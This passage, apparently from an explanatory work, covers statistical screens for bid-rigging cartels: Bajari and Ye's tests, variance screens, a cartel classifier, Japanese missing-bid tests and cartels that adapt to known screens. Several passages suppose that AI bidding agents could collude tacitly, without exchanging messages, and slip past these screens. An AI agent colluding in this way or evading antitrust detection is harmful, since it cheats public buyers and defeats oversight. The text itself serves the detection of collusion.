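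Among the 11 largest firms, 23 pairs had met in at least four auctions. To test whether the correlation r between a pair's residuals over n auctions was too large to be chance, Bajari and Ye calculated ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) × √(n − 3). For independent bidders, the result falls outside ±1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time. Four pairs fell outside that range, compared with about one expected by chance if all 23 were honest. Three of the four had met only two or three times a year and worked mostly in different areas. But Firms 2 and 4 had bid against each other 67 times, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.52, which gives a value of −4.66.

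Firms 2 and 5 had met 76 times and passed the independence test, but they were the only pair to fail the exchangeability test. Of all the possible rings, the two tests flagged two pairs, and both included the firm whose owner had gone to prison.

Bajari and Ye did not conclude that these firms were colluding. They warn that their tests can flag honest firms when the auditor's formula leaves out something that the bidders know, and give the shared subcontractor as an example. Their own first formula ignored how much of its work each firm did in the state, and many pairs failed. Contractors who heard about the pattern pointed out that familiarity with a state's regulations matters, and adding each firm's share of work in the state to the formula removed most of the failures. The contractors had no such explanation for Firm 2's bids against Firms 4 and 5. A shared supplier would not explain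 them either, since it would make the residuals of Firms 2 and 4 rise and fall together, but they moved in opposite directions.

Bajari and Ye estimated firms' costs from their bids. Suppose a firm that bids $200,000 has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and each extra $1,000 would reduce that chance by 4 percentage points. Raising the bid by $1,000 brings in another $500 on average (half of $1,000) and loses 4 per cent of the profit on the job. A competing firm raises its bid until the two are equal, which happens when the profit is $12,500, so its cost must be $187,500.

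If one of its rivals is secretly a partner that submits only cover bids, the firm has fewer real competitors, so bidding an extra $1,000 might lower its chance of winning by only 2 points. The same bid then implies a profit of $25,000 and a cost of $175,000. The bid is consistent with competition at one cost and with collusion at another, and the auditor cannot see the cost.

Bajari and Ye asked two owners of seal-coating businesses, with more than 50 years' experience between them, what profit margins were plausible. They then calculated the margins implied by competition, by a ring of Firms 2 and 4, and by a ring of Firms 2 and 5. Either ring implied margins far above what the owners thought realistic, so the calculated probability of competition was close to 1. This result depends on the honesty and good judgement of two people from the industry under suspicion, and Bajari and Ye do not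 regard it as definitive proof.

Bajari and Ye also prove that the tests cannot rule out collusion. If all the bidders formed a ring and each multiplied its competitive bid by 1.1, the bids would remain independent and exchangeable, and every contract would cost 10% more. They knew of no documented cartel that had deliberately done this. Each member would have to prepare an honest estimate for every job, including those it had agreed to lose, but this would be much less work for a ring of bidding programs.

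Bajari and Ye show that if the firms' observable costs never vary, competition and a ring of some of the bidders explain the same bids equally well, so the auditor cannot tell which one produced them.

### Bids that vary too little

The tests on costs and residuals require an authority to collect distances, workloads and cost estimates for each market, whereas a variance screen requires only the bids. It flags tenders in which the bids are unusually close together, which may happen when a ring's leader tells the other members what price to stay above and each bids slightly more.

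The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. A second measure, the relative distance, is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. It is high when the losing bids are close together and well above the winning bid. The table gives two invented tenders for the same job.

| Tender | Bids, in thousands of dollars | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
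|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 92, 97, 103, 112 | 8.5% | 0.7 |
| Ring | 100, 104, 105, 106 | 2.5% | 4.0 |

The ring's cover bidders have to leave a gap between their bids and the chosen winner's, so that the right firm wins even if somebody makes a mistake. Economists who studied bids for Japanese public works found a similar gap, with no losing bids very close to the winning one.

Prices that vary too little over time can also be a sign of collusion. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2006), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, examined a ring that sold frozen perch to the American military. When the ring collapsed, the average price fell by 16 per cent and its standard deviation more than tripled. The researchers then looked for groups of petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, with unusually steady prices, and found none.

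The best-known success of a variance screen comes from Switzerland. In *Screening for Bid Rigging: Does It Work?*, Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2018) analysed road construction tenders without any complaint or confession. Most firms in the data were not colluding, and a ring might have rigged only some of its tenders, so averages over the whole market would have hidden it. They first picked out tenders with closely spaced bids and a large gap between the winning bid and the losing ones, then looked for firms that kept appearing in them. This led them to a group of local firms that appeared to submit cover bids for one another and, to some extent, to take turns winning. The Swiss Competition Commission opened an investigation based on these findings and sanctioned the firms in 2016.

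The screen had found a cartel that nobody had reported, but it did not convict anyone. *Detecting Cartels* distinguishes screening, which identifies suspicious markets, from verification, which tries to rule out other explanations and takes far more data and time. Harrington (2021), in *Cartel screening is for companies, law firms, and economic consultancies*, similarly divides enforcement into stages, with detection followed by prosecution and then penalties. After opening an investigation, an authority can look for the messages and documents that courts usually want.

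Close bids can have innocent causes other than equal costs. If the government publishes its cost estimate before the tender, everyone may bid a few per cent below it, and firms using the same bidding software may submit similar bids. Cartels that know about screening have also learned to spread out their cover bids.

An authority can reduce false alarms by looking for a sudden change. Bids may always have been close because the firms are similar, but that would not explain bids that suddenly draw together while prices rise. *Detecting Cartels* suggests testing for a break at dates when a cartel may have begun, such as the founding of a trade association, or ended, such as the start of an investigation or the entry of a new competitor. In Oklahoma, identical asphalt bids began some time after the refiners set up an association.

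These breaks can also have innocent causes. A merger raises prices and changes bids even if no cartel follows, and a trade association may legitimately give its members the same information. If all the paving firms in a county installed bidding agents in the same spring, the bids would also show a break, but an investigator could not tell from the bids alone whether the agents were colluding or had merely replaced people who estimated costs badly.

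### Training a classifier on 73 cartels

An authority can use machine learning to find which combinations of screens distinguish cartels from honest firms. Earlier studies trained and tested such programs on a handful of cartels, often in a single industry. In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025) assembled 73 proven cases from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden, covering 2004 to 2021.

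The contract labels are based on court and competition-authority records. Every contract a convicted firm won while its cartel was running counted as a cartel contract, and every contract the same firms won after the investigation started counted as honest. This gave 6,548 cartel contracts and 9,068 honest ones. These labels are imprecise. A member of a school-meals cartel may have won an office catering contract fairly, but it counts as rigged. Some firms may have gone on colluding after they were caught. Any other change around the same time, such as in the economy or the purchasing rules, would also separate the two groups.

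The researchers wanted a method that would work on data governments already publish, so they had to do without the variance screen, since most of the countries did not record losing bids. They used six indicators instead:

- the final price relative to the official estimate
- the number of bids
- the number of different buyers and markets in which a firm won work, relative to its number of contracts
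- whether the winner used subcontractors
- whether the winner was a consortium
- how far the first digits of contract prices departed from Benford's law, a pattern in which many natural sets of numbers start with 1 about 30 per cent of the time and with 9 less than 5 per cent of the time

They added the firm's size and industry and averaged many of the indicators over a year. Their best program was a random forest, which builds 1,000 decision trees and combines their answers. Each tree sorts contracts by a series of questions, such as whether there were more than eight bids.

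Several indicators could point to a cartel at either high or low values. For example, the program gave high scores to firms whose tenders attracted either very few bids or very many. Fazekas and colleagues explain that some cartels agree to stay out of one another's tenders, while others use many cover bidders. A rule that flagged only tenders with few bids would miss the second kind of cartel and might even rate its tenders as highly competitive.

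The program's performance depended on how much the test cases differed from its training cases. The table gives the results for the random forest.

| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cartel, used for both training and testing | 93–97% | not given | not given |
| New contracts, mostly from cartels used in training | 84% | 0.90 | 12% |
| Cartels left out of training | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
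| A country left out of training | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

Fazekas and colleagues report accuracy of 70 to 84 per cent across many cartels. These figures overstate the program's skill, because 58 per cent of the contracts were honest and a program that always answered "honest" would have been right that often. The program's AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, falls from 0.90 to 0.66 on cartels it has not seen and to 0.58 on new countries. Other algorithms did slightly better on unseen cartels, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but none came close to the results for familiar cartels.

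The drop suggests that much of what a classifier learns from a single cartel is that cartel's own habits. These habits make the classifier good at helping an authority find more contracts of a cartel it already knows about. The classifier is much weaker at finding unknown cartels, which is the harder and more common task.

Bids from AI agents would differ more from the training data than bids from a paving cartel in a neighbouring country. No court has convicted a ring of AI agents, so there are no labelled contracts to learn from. Honest firms would bid differently too. Preparing a bid currently takes people's time, so most firms enter only tenders they might win. If an agent can prepare a bid for almost nothing, honest firms may enter everything, and tenders with very many bids, which the program associates with cover bidding, would become ordinary. Nobody has measured how far the false-positive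 rate would rise. The figures for unseen cartels, all run by people, are more likely to overstate than understate how well the program would detect collusion between AI agents.

Fazekas and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that models of this kind are ready for real use, provided that authorities keep retraining them on new cases. They also think cartels will find it hard to adapt, because hiding the traces requires lower prices or more communication, and communication produces evidence. This argument is reasonable for people who have to meet to coordinate, but it applies less to agents that can coordinate without exchanging messages.

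### From a flag to a suspect

As with shills, even a good screen flags mostly honest tenders if rigging is rare. Suppose an authority examines 1,000 tenders, of which 50 are rigged, using a screen with 80 per cent power and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. The screen flags 40 of the rigged tenders and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only about 30 per cent of the 135 flagged tenders are rigged.

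By the same calculation, the classifier's flags would be right less often in an authority's office than they were in the study. In the test on familiar cartels, 40 per cent of the contracts came from cartels. The classifier, a random forest, caught 81 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the honest contracts, so 80 per cent of its flags were right. In a market where 5 per cent of contracts were rigged, the same error rates would make about 24 per cent of its flags right. With the 43 per cent false-positive rate for unseen cartels, the figure would be about 9 per cent, even if the classifier still caught four cartel contracts in five.

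This also casts doubt on Fazekas and colleagues' conclusion that firms engaging in potentially collusive behaviour won about a third of the contracts in the seven countries. Their program gave all 3.3 million contracts an average risk score of 44 per cent. But 42 per cent of the contracts in the training data came from cartels, so a program that had learned nothing would have given every contract a score of about 42 per cent. The scores may still be useful for ranking markets, but they are poor evidence of how common cartels are.

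A second sign of rigging helps most if its innocent causes differ from those of the first. Suppose the authority applies another test with the same error rates to the 135 flagged tenders. It would keep 32 of the rigged tenders and 9 or 10 of the honest ones, so about 77 per cent of those left would be rigged. But the authority would now miss 18 rigged tenders instead of 10. And if both tests measure how close the bids are, both will flag two honest firms that use the same subcontractor. A search for subcontracts between the bidders would be a better second test.

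The Swiss researchers improved accuracy in a different way, by looking for firms that appeared in many suspicious tenders. An honest firm may end up in one tender with close bids by chance, but it is much less likely to be in 20 of them with the same four rivals and win every fifth one.

By 2025, several competition authorities besides South Korea's had built screens of this kind. Spain's CNMC developed a machine-learning tool called BRAVA to look for suspicious bids, and Brazil's CADE has a data-mining project called Cérebro. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority said in early 2025 that it was piloting an AI tool to scan bidding data. But authorities still relied mainly on whistleblowers to find cartels, according to Fazekas and colleagues.

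## Missing bids in Japanese public works

The tests economists ran on paving firms and dairies can flag an honest firm if the bidders know something about costs that the auditor doesn't. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of collusion that an auditor could detect without knowing the firms' costs. They started from an oddity in Japanese public works contracts, where very few losing bids were just above the winning bid.

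### The gap beside the winning bid

The researchers used two sets of first-price sealed-bid auctions. The reserve price in these auctions is the most the government will pay.

| | City auctions | National auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 14 municipalities in Ibaraki prefecture and the Tohoku region | Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation |
| Years | 2004–2018 | 2001–2006 |
| Number of auctions | 7,111 | 78,272 |
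| Average reserve price | 23.2 million yen (about $230,000) | 105.1 million yen (about $1 million) |
| Lowest first bid, as a share of the reserve price | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Average number of bidders | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Reserve price known to bidders | Yes | No |

If every bid in a national auction was above the secret reserve price, the ministry announced the lowest bid and the firms bid again. About three-quarters of the auctions ended in the first round, and the researchers studied the first-round bids.

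Each bid has a margin, which is the bid minus the lowest rival bid, divided by the reserve price. If the reserve price is $100,000 and three firms bid $94,000, $96,000 and $97,000, the winner's margin is −2 per cent and the losers' margins are +2 and +3 per cent.

Firms that prepare their bids separately should sometimes lose by very small margins. Losing by 0.1 per cent should be about as likely as losing by 0.5 per cent, so a chart of the margins by which many bids won or lost should not dip at zero. In both Japanese datasets, the chart has a hump on each side of zero and a dip between them. The dip is narrow. Very close losses were rare, but half of the losing bids in the city auctions, and about a quarter in the national ones, missed winning by no more than 2 per cent of the reserve price.

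The gap surrounds only the winning bid. The *Supplement to "Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions"* (2022) removes the lowest bid from every auction, recalculates the margins among the losing bids, and finds no gap beside the lowest of them.

### Why a firm acting alone would raise its bid

Almost any winner could have bid slightly more and still won, but it learns this only after the buyer opens the other bids. Bidding lower than necessary is therefore not suspicious in a single auction, but it is over hundreds, because the firm could have learned from the earlier ones.

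Suppose a road firm bids $100,000 for each of 1,000 contracts and wins 300 of them. From the losing bids, an auditor finds that the firm would have won 298 contracts if it had bid 2 per cent more. The bids were sealed, so no rival could have reacted to the higher bid in the same auction. The table shows the firm's profit for several possible costs per job.

| Cost of each job | Profit from 300 jobs at $100,000 | Profit from 298 jobs at $102,000 | Gain |
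|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30,000,000 | $30,396,000 | $396,000 |
| $50,000 | $15,000,000 | $15,496,000 | $496,000 |
| $90,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,576,000 | $576,000 |

The firm would have earned more by bidding higher even if its jobs cost nothing, which is the assumption most favourable to its innocence. Higher costs make the gain larger, because the firm avoids the cost of the two jobs it loses.

The general argument takes two steps. Let c be the firm's cost and D(b) its chance of winning with a bid of b, so that its average profit is (b − c) × D(b). If b is a best response, no higher bid b′ can earn more, which means that

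(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) × D(b′).

Moving the terms with c to one side gives

b × D(b) − b′ × D(b′) ≥ c × [D(b) − D(b′)].

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because a higher bid never wins more often and the cost of a job is never below zero. So b × D(b) must be at least b′ × D(b′), which means a competitive firm cannot increase its average revenue by raising its bid.

Economists express the same condition as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in the chance of winning for each 1 per cent added to the bid:

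[ln D(b′) − ln D(b)] ÷ [ln b′ − ln b] ≤ −1.

The road firm's elasticity of demand is ln(0.298 ÷ 0.300) ÷ ln(1.02), or about −0.34. Competition requires an elasticity of −1 or below. To meet that threshold, the firm would have to lose at least six of its 300 contracts, rather than two, by raising its bids 2%.

The cost c has dropped out of the condition, so the auditor does not need to estimate it. Bajari and Ye had to ask people in the industry which profit margins were plausible, but an auditor using the elasticity test only has to check whether any cost could justify the bids. A shared subcontractor made two innocent firms look guilty in the test of residual correlation, but it does not have that effect here. It raises both firms' costs, yet neither would pass up a higher price that loses it almost no work.

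A cartel also cannot pass this test just by making its bids follow its costs. Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino did that from 1999 to 2005, allocating contracts partly by distance and workload. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) found that cost-based tests often wrongly classified these firms as competitive.

The auditor also cannot see what the firm knew about its chances. For example, the firm may have heard that a rival was short of crews. Chassang and colleagues prove that if firms see past bids and learn from them, the win rate the auditor calculates approaches the average of the firm's own estimates over many auctions. A firm may misjudge its chances in one auction, but it will not keep making the same mistake. The probability that the win rate and the average estimate differ by more than ν is at most 2e^(−ν²n ÷ 2N), where n is the number of bids and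 N is the largest number of bidders in any auction. With 100,000 bids and up to ten bidders per auction, the probability of a difference of more than 3 percentage points is at most about 2 per cent.

The averaging works only if the auditor picks auctions by something the firm knew when it bid, such as the town, the industry or the size of its own bid. If the auditor instead picked auctions a firm won by a wide margin, any honest firm would look guilty, because it could have bid slightly higher and still won them all.

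The argument does not apply directly to sales such as those on eBay, because a job cannot cost less than zero but the value a buyer places on an item has no natural upper limit. An auditor would have to assume a limit before testing whether buyers were competing.

### Adding a price cut to the test

On the full Japanese datasets, the elasticity test detected very little. The gap is easy to see in the charts, but enough close losing bids remained for nearly all the bidding to pass. The researchers suggest that honest auctions in the data diluted the evidence from rigged ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Data Driven Regulation* (2019), applied a test of this kind separately to the 30 firms that bid most often in the national auctions and flagged three. That version called the pattern inconsistent with competition, but the abstract of the version published in *Econometrica* in 2022 makes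 this claim only for the pattern's "extreme forms".

Many losing bids fell just beyond the gap, so a slightly lower bid would have won many more auctions. Bidding 2 per cent less would have raised a firm's chance of winning, on average, from 16.3 to 56.9 per cent in the city auctions and from 10.8 to 33.2 per cent in the national ones.

If a city firm with these average chances bids $100,000, cutting the bid to $98,000 would raise its expected profit unless the job costs about $97,200 or more. So if the firm is competing, its profit on the job is at most about $2,800. Raising the bid by $100 would increase a profit of $2,800 to $2,900, which is worthwhile unless the firm loses more than 3.4 per cent of its wins. A firm with no costs would gain from the same increase only if it lost less than about 0.1 per cent of its wins. Once the auditor has ruled out low costs, competition may therefore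 no longer explain a gap in the bids.

The researchers used both comparisons to calculate the largest share of a firm's bids that could be competitive, assuming that firms charge between 2.5 and 50 per cent more than their costs. With 95 per cent confidence, this share was below 100 per cent for 18 of the 30 most active firms in the city auctions and 24 of the 30 in the national ones. At most 71 per cent of one national firm's 2,547 bids could have been competitive. The evidence against the city firms was weaker, as the share was 93 per cent or more for 15 of the 18.

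The stronger test depends more on assumptions about costs than the elasticity test does. An honest firm that works for a 1 per cent markup has good reason not to cut its bid, but the auditor assumes a minimum markup that rules out this explanation. Chassang and colleagues cite estimates of markups on Michigan highway contracts that start at 0.1 per cent, so some honest bids probably have markups below their minimum.

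The test also gives different results from the relative distance, which helped uncover the Swiss road cartel. 59 of the 60 Japanese firms had a relative distance of at least 1 in more than half of their auctions, so the Swiss screen would cast some suspicion on nearly all of them. There was almost no correlation between how often a firm had such auctions and how few of its bids were competitive. One reason may be that the Swiss screen does not account for what a firm would gain by cutting its bid.

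### Evidence from cartel cases

Firms collude to raise prices, so a gap caused by collusion should be more pronounced where bids are high. In the national auctions, the dip was much deeper among bids above 90 per cent of the reserve price than among those below 80 per cent. In the city auctions, the share of bids that could be competitive was smaller among bids of at least 90 per cent of the reserve price than among lower bids.

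The national data include four bidding rings that Japan's Fair Trade Commission implicated. Their members installed electric traffic signs, built the upper structures of bridges, supplied pre-stressed concrete and built floodgates. In three of the four rings, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. It remained among the concrete firms, which at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

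Some of these comparisons rest on few bids. The bridge builders made only 58 bids after the investigation, too few to calculate a reliable share. Whether the floodgate builders still looked uncompetitive afterwards depended on whether the auditor tested a hypothetical increase in their bids of 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. A cartel may also continue after the gap disappears. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms that began to pass a test for bid rigging after an intervention, and concluded that the firms had hidden the evidence and continued to collude.

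In October 2009 a television programme and a police investigation exposed alleged collusion among asphalt suppliers in Montreal, Canada. Clark, Coviello and De Leverano (2020), in *Complementary Bidding and the Collusive Arrangement*, found that before the investigation the losing bids clustered close to the winning bid, but with a small gap beside it. The pattern disappeared after the investigation. It was much less pronounced in Quebec City, where there were no allegations, so a province-wide change is unlikely to explain the result.

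Clark and colleagues built a screen from the same check that the Japanese researchers used, comparing the margins of all bids with the margins after removing the winners. It flagged Montreal before the investigation but not afterwards, and it did not flag Quebec City in either period. Buri, Aaltio and colleagues tested the screen in *Complementary bidding and cartel detection* (2023) on asphalt cartels in Finland and Sweden whose members had been found guilty in court. It flagged both cartels. After the investigation, the sign of collusion disappeared in Finland, but a weak one remained in Sweden, either because some firms were still colluding or because honest firms' bids had left a gap in the margins.

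A gap between the winning bid and the next lowest protects a cartel against mistakes in its bids, but standard theories of collusion do not predict one. In those theories, a designated loser bids just above the winner, so that the winner has no reason to bid higher. With a gap, the winner could gain by raising its bid, so the cartel needs some other way to restrain it.

*Data Driven Regulation* suggests that cartels may also want to avoid attention, since authorities treat identical bids, such as those of Oklahoma's asphalt suppliers, as a warning sign. Testimony from the Montreal case supports both explanations: the winner left a small margin to avoid detection and in case of errors in submitting the bids. Buri and colleagues also cite an internal document from a marine hose cartel that advised leaving a small difference between the two lowest bids.

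### Innocent explanations

Chassang and colleagues considered several innocent causes of the gap, including bidding in round numbers, which would make tiny margins rare. If that were the cause, the gap would be similar among high and low bids, and before and after an investigation.

Winners might also bid too low on purpose and recover the money by renegotiating the contract. The Japanese contracts limit this because the government pays for extra work at its estimated cost multiplied by the ratio of the firm's original bid to the reserve price. A firm that bid 90 per cent of the reserve price receives 90 per cent of the estimated cost of the extra work. The gap was just as visible in auctions where the price did not rise afterwards.

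A full order book raises a firm's cost of taking on another contract, which makes a higher bid more attractive and the gap harder to explain. A firm that wants experience might accept a job at a loss, as though its cost were below zero, and the proof would not apply to it. But such a firm should be especially keen to cut its bid by 2 per cent, which would have won many more contracts.

Mistakes are harder to rule out as an explanation. Random errors would blur a gap rather than create one, and firms that bid hundreds of times have many chances to learn. But, as the researchers acknowledge, a firm that consistently misjudges its rivals can fail the test without colluding. Bidding agents could fail it the same way. If several firms trained their agents on records from a formerly rigged market, the agents might keep bidding as though close losing bids were rare until they had seen enough new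 auctions to correct the error.

The test also cannot distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion. Two agents that had each learned to avoid bidding close to the other could fail it just as a cartel would.

### Cartels that leave no gap

Like the variance screen, the test works only where records include the losing bids. If the auditor pools auctions from many towns and a cartel operates in only some of them, honest bids from the others can fill in the gap. Testing each town separately avoids this, but the samples are smaller, and among hundreds of tests some will flag honest firms by chance.

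A cartel whose losers bid just above the winner leaves no gap. Bidding that close is riskier for people, who may get a number wrong, than for programs that can exchange or calculate exact figures. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, devised a test for markets with many near-ties. Firms may take turns winning for innocent reasons, since a firm that has just won a contract is busier and so has higher costs. But when two competing firms bid almost the same amount, the winner should be close to random. If the less busy firm or the previous supplier keeps winning the near-ties, the firms are probably colluding.

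A cartel that fills the gap with close losing bids also creates a new weakness, because each loser could then have won by cutting its bid very slightly. The stronger version of the Japanese test accounts for such cuts. Alongside this work, Chassang and colleagues developed the theory of safe tests, which covers how far cartels can exploit what they know about a screen.

Neither version of the test would catch the ring that Bajari and Ye imagined, in which every firm calculates an honest bid and multiplies it by 1.1. Because all the bids rise in proportion, raising one by 2 per cent would lose the same contracts as it would under honest bidding, and cutting one by 2 per cent would win the same contracts. The elasticity would therefore not change. The auditor could explain every bid by supposing that the firms' costs were 10 per cent higher than they really were.

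## Cartels that know how they are screened

The Japanese tests examined old bids from firms that had little reason to expect screening. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) studies firms that know which test the authority will run and plan their bids around it. With some tests, a cartel can both hide the pattern the authority looks for and use the authority's fine to deter its own members from breaking their agreement.

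### A fine that holds a cartel together

One example is the test for sudden price breaks, which authorities use because a sudden change in prices may mark the start or end of a cartel. Suppose two firms bid for a series of contracts that cost them nothing to carry out, with a reserve price of $100,000 (these numbers are invented). The firms are impatient and value a dollar earned at the next auction at only 40 cents today. If both always bid $100,000, each wins half the time, and its share of the current and all future auctions is worth $50,000 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $83,000. A firm that bids $99,999 instead wins almost $100,000 at once. Cheating is therefore more profitable even if a price war wipes out all later profit, so the cartel cannot last and competition drives the price down to the firms' cost of zero.

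Now the authority announces that it will check the winning bids after the third auction. If all the bids before some point differ by more than $10,000 from all the bids after it, each firm pays a $150,000 fine. This lets the firms collude by agreeing to bid $100,000 in the first two auctions and $90,000 in the third, and to bid zero for ever if anyone undercuts. Because the fall to zero would fail the test, a firm that cheats would also be fined. The table shows a firm's expected discounted earnings from each auction onwards.

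| Auction | Keeping to the agreement | Undercutting, before the fine | Fine, discounted | Undercutting, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77,200 | $100,000 | $24,000 | $76,000 |
| 2 | $68,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $150,000 | −$60,000 |

Undercutting no longer pays in any of the three auctions. The buyer, who would have paid nothing without the authority's help, pays $290,000.

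The cheated firm also has to pay the fine, but if it expects the other firm to bid zero, it cannot prevent the break by bidding high, because the lowest bid wins. The $90,000 in the third auction is the lowest price that does not count as a break. If the firms had agreed on $100,000 again, either could have undercut the other by a few thousand dollars without triggering the test.

Ortner and colleagues credit the general idea to Cyrenne (1999) and Harrington (2004), who studied authorities that investigate when prices move sharply. The example needs a large fine and a test that everyone knows about. The test must also be flawed in that a firm that leaves the cartel and bids honestly still fails, because of the price war that follows.

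### Tests that an honest firm can always pass

A safe test avoids this flaw. Ortner and colleagues call a test safe if a competitive firm, one that always plays its best response, passes with a probability that approaches 1 as the authority examines more auctions. This must hold for any costs and information the authority considers possible, and whatever the other firms do. The break test does not meet the last condition, because an honest firm caught in other firms' price war will also show a break.

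If the authority uses a safe test, a firm that wants to leave the cartel can undercut the others and then play its best response in every later auction. It never expects to lose money that way, because it can always stay out, and it is almost certain to pass the test. The other firms can still start a price war, as they could without the authority, but they cannot add a fine to it. The test therefore doesn't change the worst punishment they can threaten or the highest price that the threat can sustain.

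Ortner and colleagues prove this up to a small error equal to the test's false-positive rate times the discounted fine. If one in 1,000 honest firms would fail the test and the fine is $150,000, the threat is worth at most $150. The test can also cost firms in a competitive industry at most that amount.

The proof implies that a firm can be sure of passing a test only if it leaves the cartel and starts bidding honestly before the first auction the test covers. A firm that leaves partway through already has suspicious bids on record.

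Ortner and colleagues also checked which established screens are safe and which unsafe ones a cartel could use against its own members.

| Screen | Safe? | Could a cartel use it as a threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden price breaks | No | Yes, by starting a price war |
| Exchangeable bids | No | Yes. If two members respond to the same cost in opposite ways, a third cannot match both |
| Independent residuals | Yes, if the authority's assumptions about costs are right | No |
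| Losing bids that ignore costs | No | Unlikely, because any firm can choose to make its bids follow its costs |
| Winners with light order books | No | Yes, by letting the target win only when it has little other work |
| Order books compared only in near-ties | Yes | No |

The variance screen is also unlikely to be safe, because it judges whole auctions. An honest firm that bids against a ring appears in the same suspicious auctions as the ring's members.

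### Making it expensive to pass

A cartel that knows about a safe test will usually pass it. Just before the window opens, each member can leave at almost no risk, so it will stay only if it expects to earn more from collusion than it expects to pay in fines. If the fine is 50 times the most that a firm could earn by colluding, a member's chance of failing the test is at most 2 per cent plus the false-positive rate.

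An authority therefore cannot judge a safe test by the number of firms it flags. It would see few flags whether the test had broken up every cartel or every cartel had learned to pass. Prices are a better guide, because cartels can pass some tests only by giving up profit.

Ortner and colleagues show this with a test that counts how often a firm loses by a tiny margin. Such losses should be common in a cartel whose losers bid just above the winner, but rare among honest firms if preparing a bid costs money. Ortner and colleagues cite an estimate from California highway auctions that preparing a bid costs 2.2 to 3.9 per cent of the engineer's cost estimate. Suppose a bid for a contract with a reserve price of $100,000 costs at least $2,500 to prepare. An honest firm will bid only if it expects to recover that money, so it must make at least $2,500 on a job it wins. Bidding $250 less would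 reduce this profit by at most a tenth. If the firm were losing more than 10 per cent of its auctions by less than $250, the extra wins would more than make up for the lower price, so it would already have cut its bid.

In general, an honest firm loses by less than Δ in at most a fraction Δ ÷ κ of its auctions, where κ is the least that a bid can cost to prepare. The authority sets its limit higher than that to allow for bad luck. If the limit in this example is 30 per cent, the chance that an honest firm exceeds it over M auctions is at most e^(−α²M ÷ 2), where α = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Over 200 auctions, that chance is less than 2 per cent.

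To see how the test affects a cartel, suppose two firms each pay $2,500 to prepare a bid and nothing to do the job. The buyer cancels any auction with only one bidder, so the firms can't take turns staying away. (North Carolina, for example, requires at least three competitive bids for public construction work.) Without the test, the firms' best scheme is for both to bid $100,000 in every auction. They can sustain it if a dollar at the next auction is worth at least 51.3 cents to them now.

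Their tied bids would fail the test. Each firm may have a near-loss in at most 30 per cent of auctions, so the bids must be $250 or more apart in at least 40 per cent of auctions. No bid can exceed $100,000, so the winner receives at most $99,750 in those auctions. Passing the test costs the cartel at least $100 per auction on average.

A cartel that is only just stable cannot withstand even a $100 drop in expected joint profit per auction. The highest price the firms can sustain is proportional to the future profit they expect, because a cheat would lose that profit. At the minimum level of patience, an expected joint profit of $95,000 per auction is just enough to sustain a price of $100,000. At $94,900, the price can be no higher than about $99,895. The firms therefore have to lower their price in the auction before the window opens, which reduces the future profit they expect at the auction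 before that, and so on. The shortfall grows by about 2.6 per cent with each step back. About 275 auctions before the window opens, the firms would have almost no future profit left to protect, so with a test that far ahead they could not sustain a high price even at the beginning.

Ortner and colleagues prove this collapse only for firms that are barely patient enough to collude. Firms that meet at auction every month would normally value a dollar next month almost as much as a dollar today. By the arithmetic above, such a cartel could give up its $100 per auction while the window lasted and survive. The proof also assumes that firms can reason backwards through hundreds of auctions. The result therefore shows that a safe test can destroy a cartel, but it doesn't predict how often one would.

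### The gap in Tsuchiura

A cartel could respond to the test on near-ties by telling its losers to bid well above the winner. Ortner and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between May 2007 and October 2009. The median auction had five bidders and a winning bid of about $98,000, and the reserve price was public. Chassang and Ortner (2019) had already found independent evidence of collusion in these auctions. Winning bids fell after the city introduced minimum prices, the opposite of what one would expect under competition. A minimum price weakens a cartel because it limits how far members can cut prices to punish one who cheats.

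Bidders in Tsuchiura seem to have avoided both patterns that the test penalises. Very few bids won or lost by a tiny margin, and few winning bids were close to the reserve price. But the lack of near-ties is itself a sign of collusion, which Chassang and colleagues had also found elsewhere in Japan. Since the test for missing bids is also safe, an authority can use it to catch a cartel that has adapted to the test on near-ties.

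The evidence that the bidders were adapting to a screen is indirect, because no one has shown that the firms knew of or feared one. In an early draft, Ortner, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021) wrote that cartels' responses to tests explain the unusual Japanese bids, but in the 2022 version they call the evidence "suggestive". They cite similar behaviour elsewhere, such as companies that keep their mergers just below the size at which regulators take a closer look. Testimony about Montreal's asphalt cartel, whose winners left a margin partly to avoid detection, also supports this explanation.

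*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve the authorities. It examines court documents about a ring of contractors in the town of Kumatori, also in Japan. The members took turns winning, and an intermediary passed on instructions. When cheating was a concern, the designated losers learned what to bid but not what the winner would bid, and the winner sometimes bid well below them.

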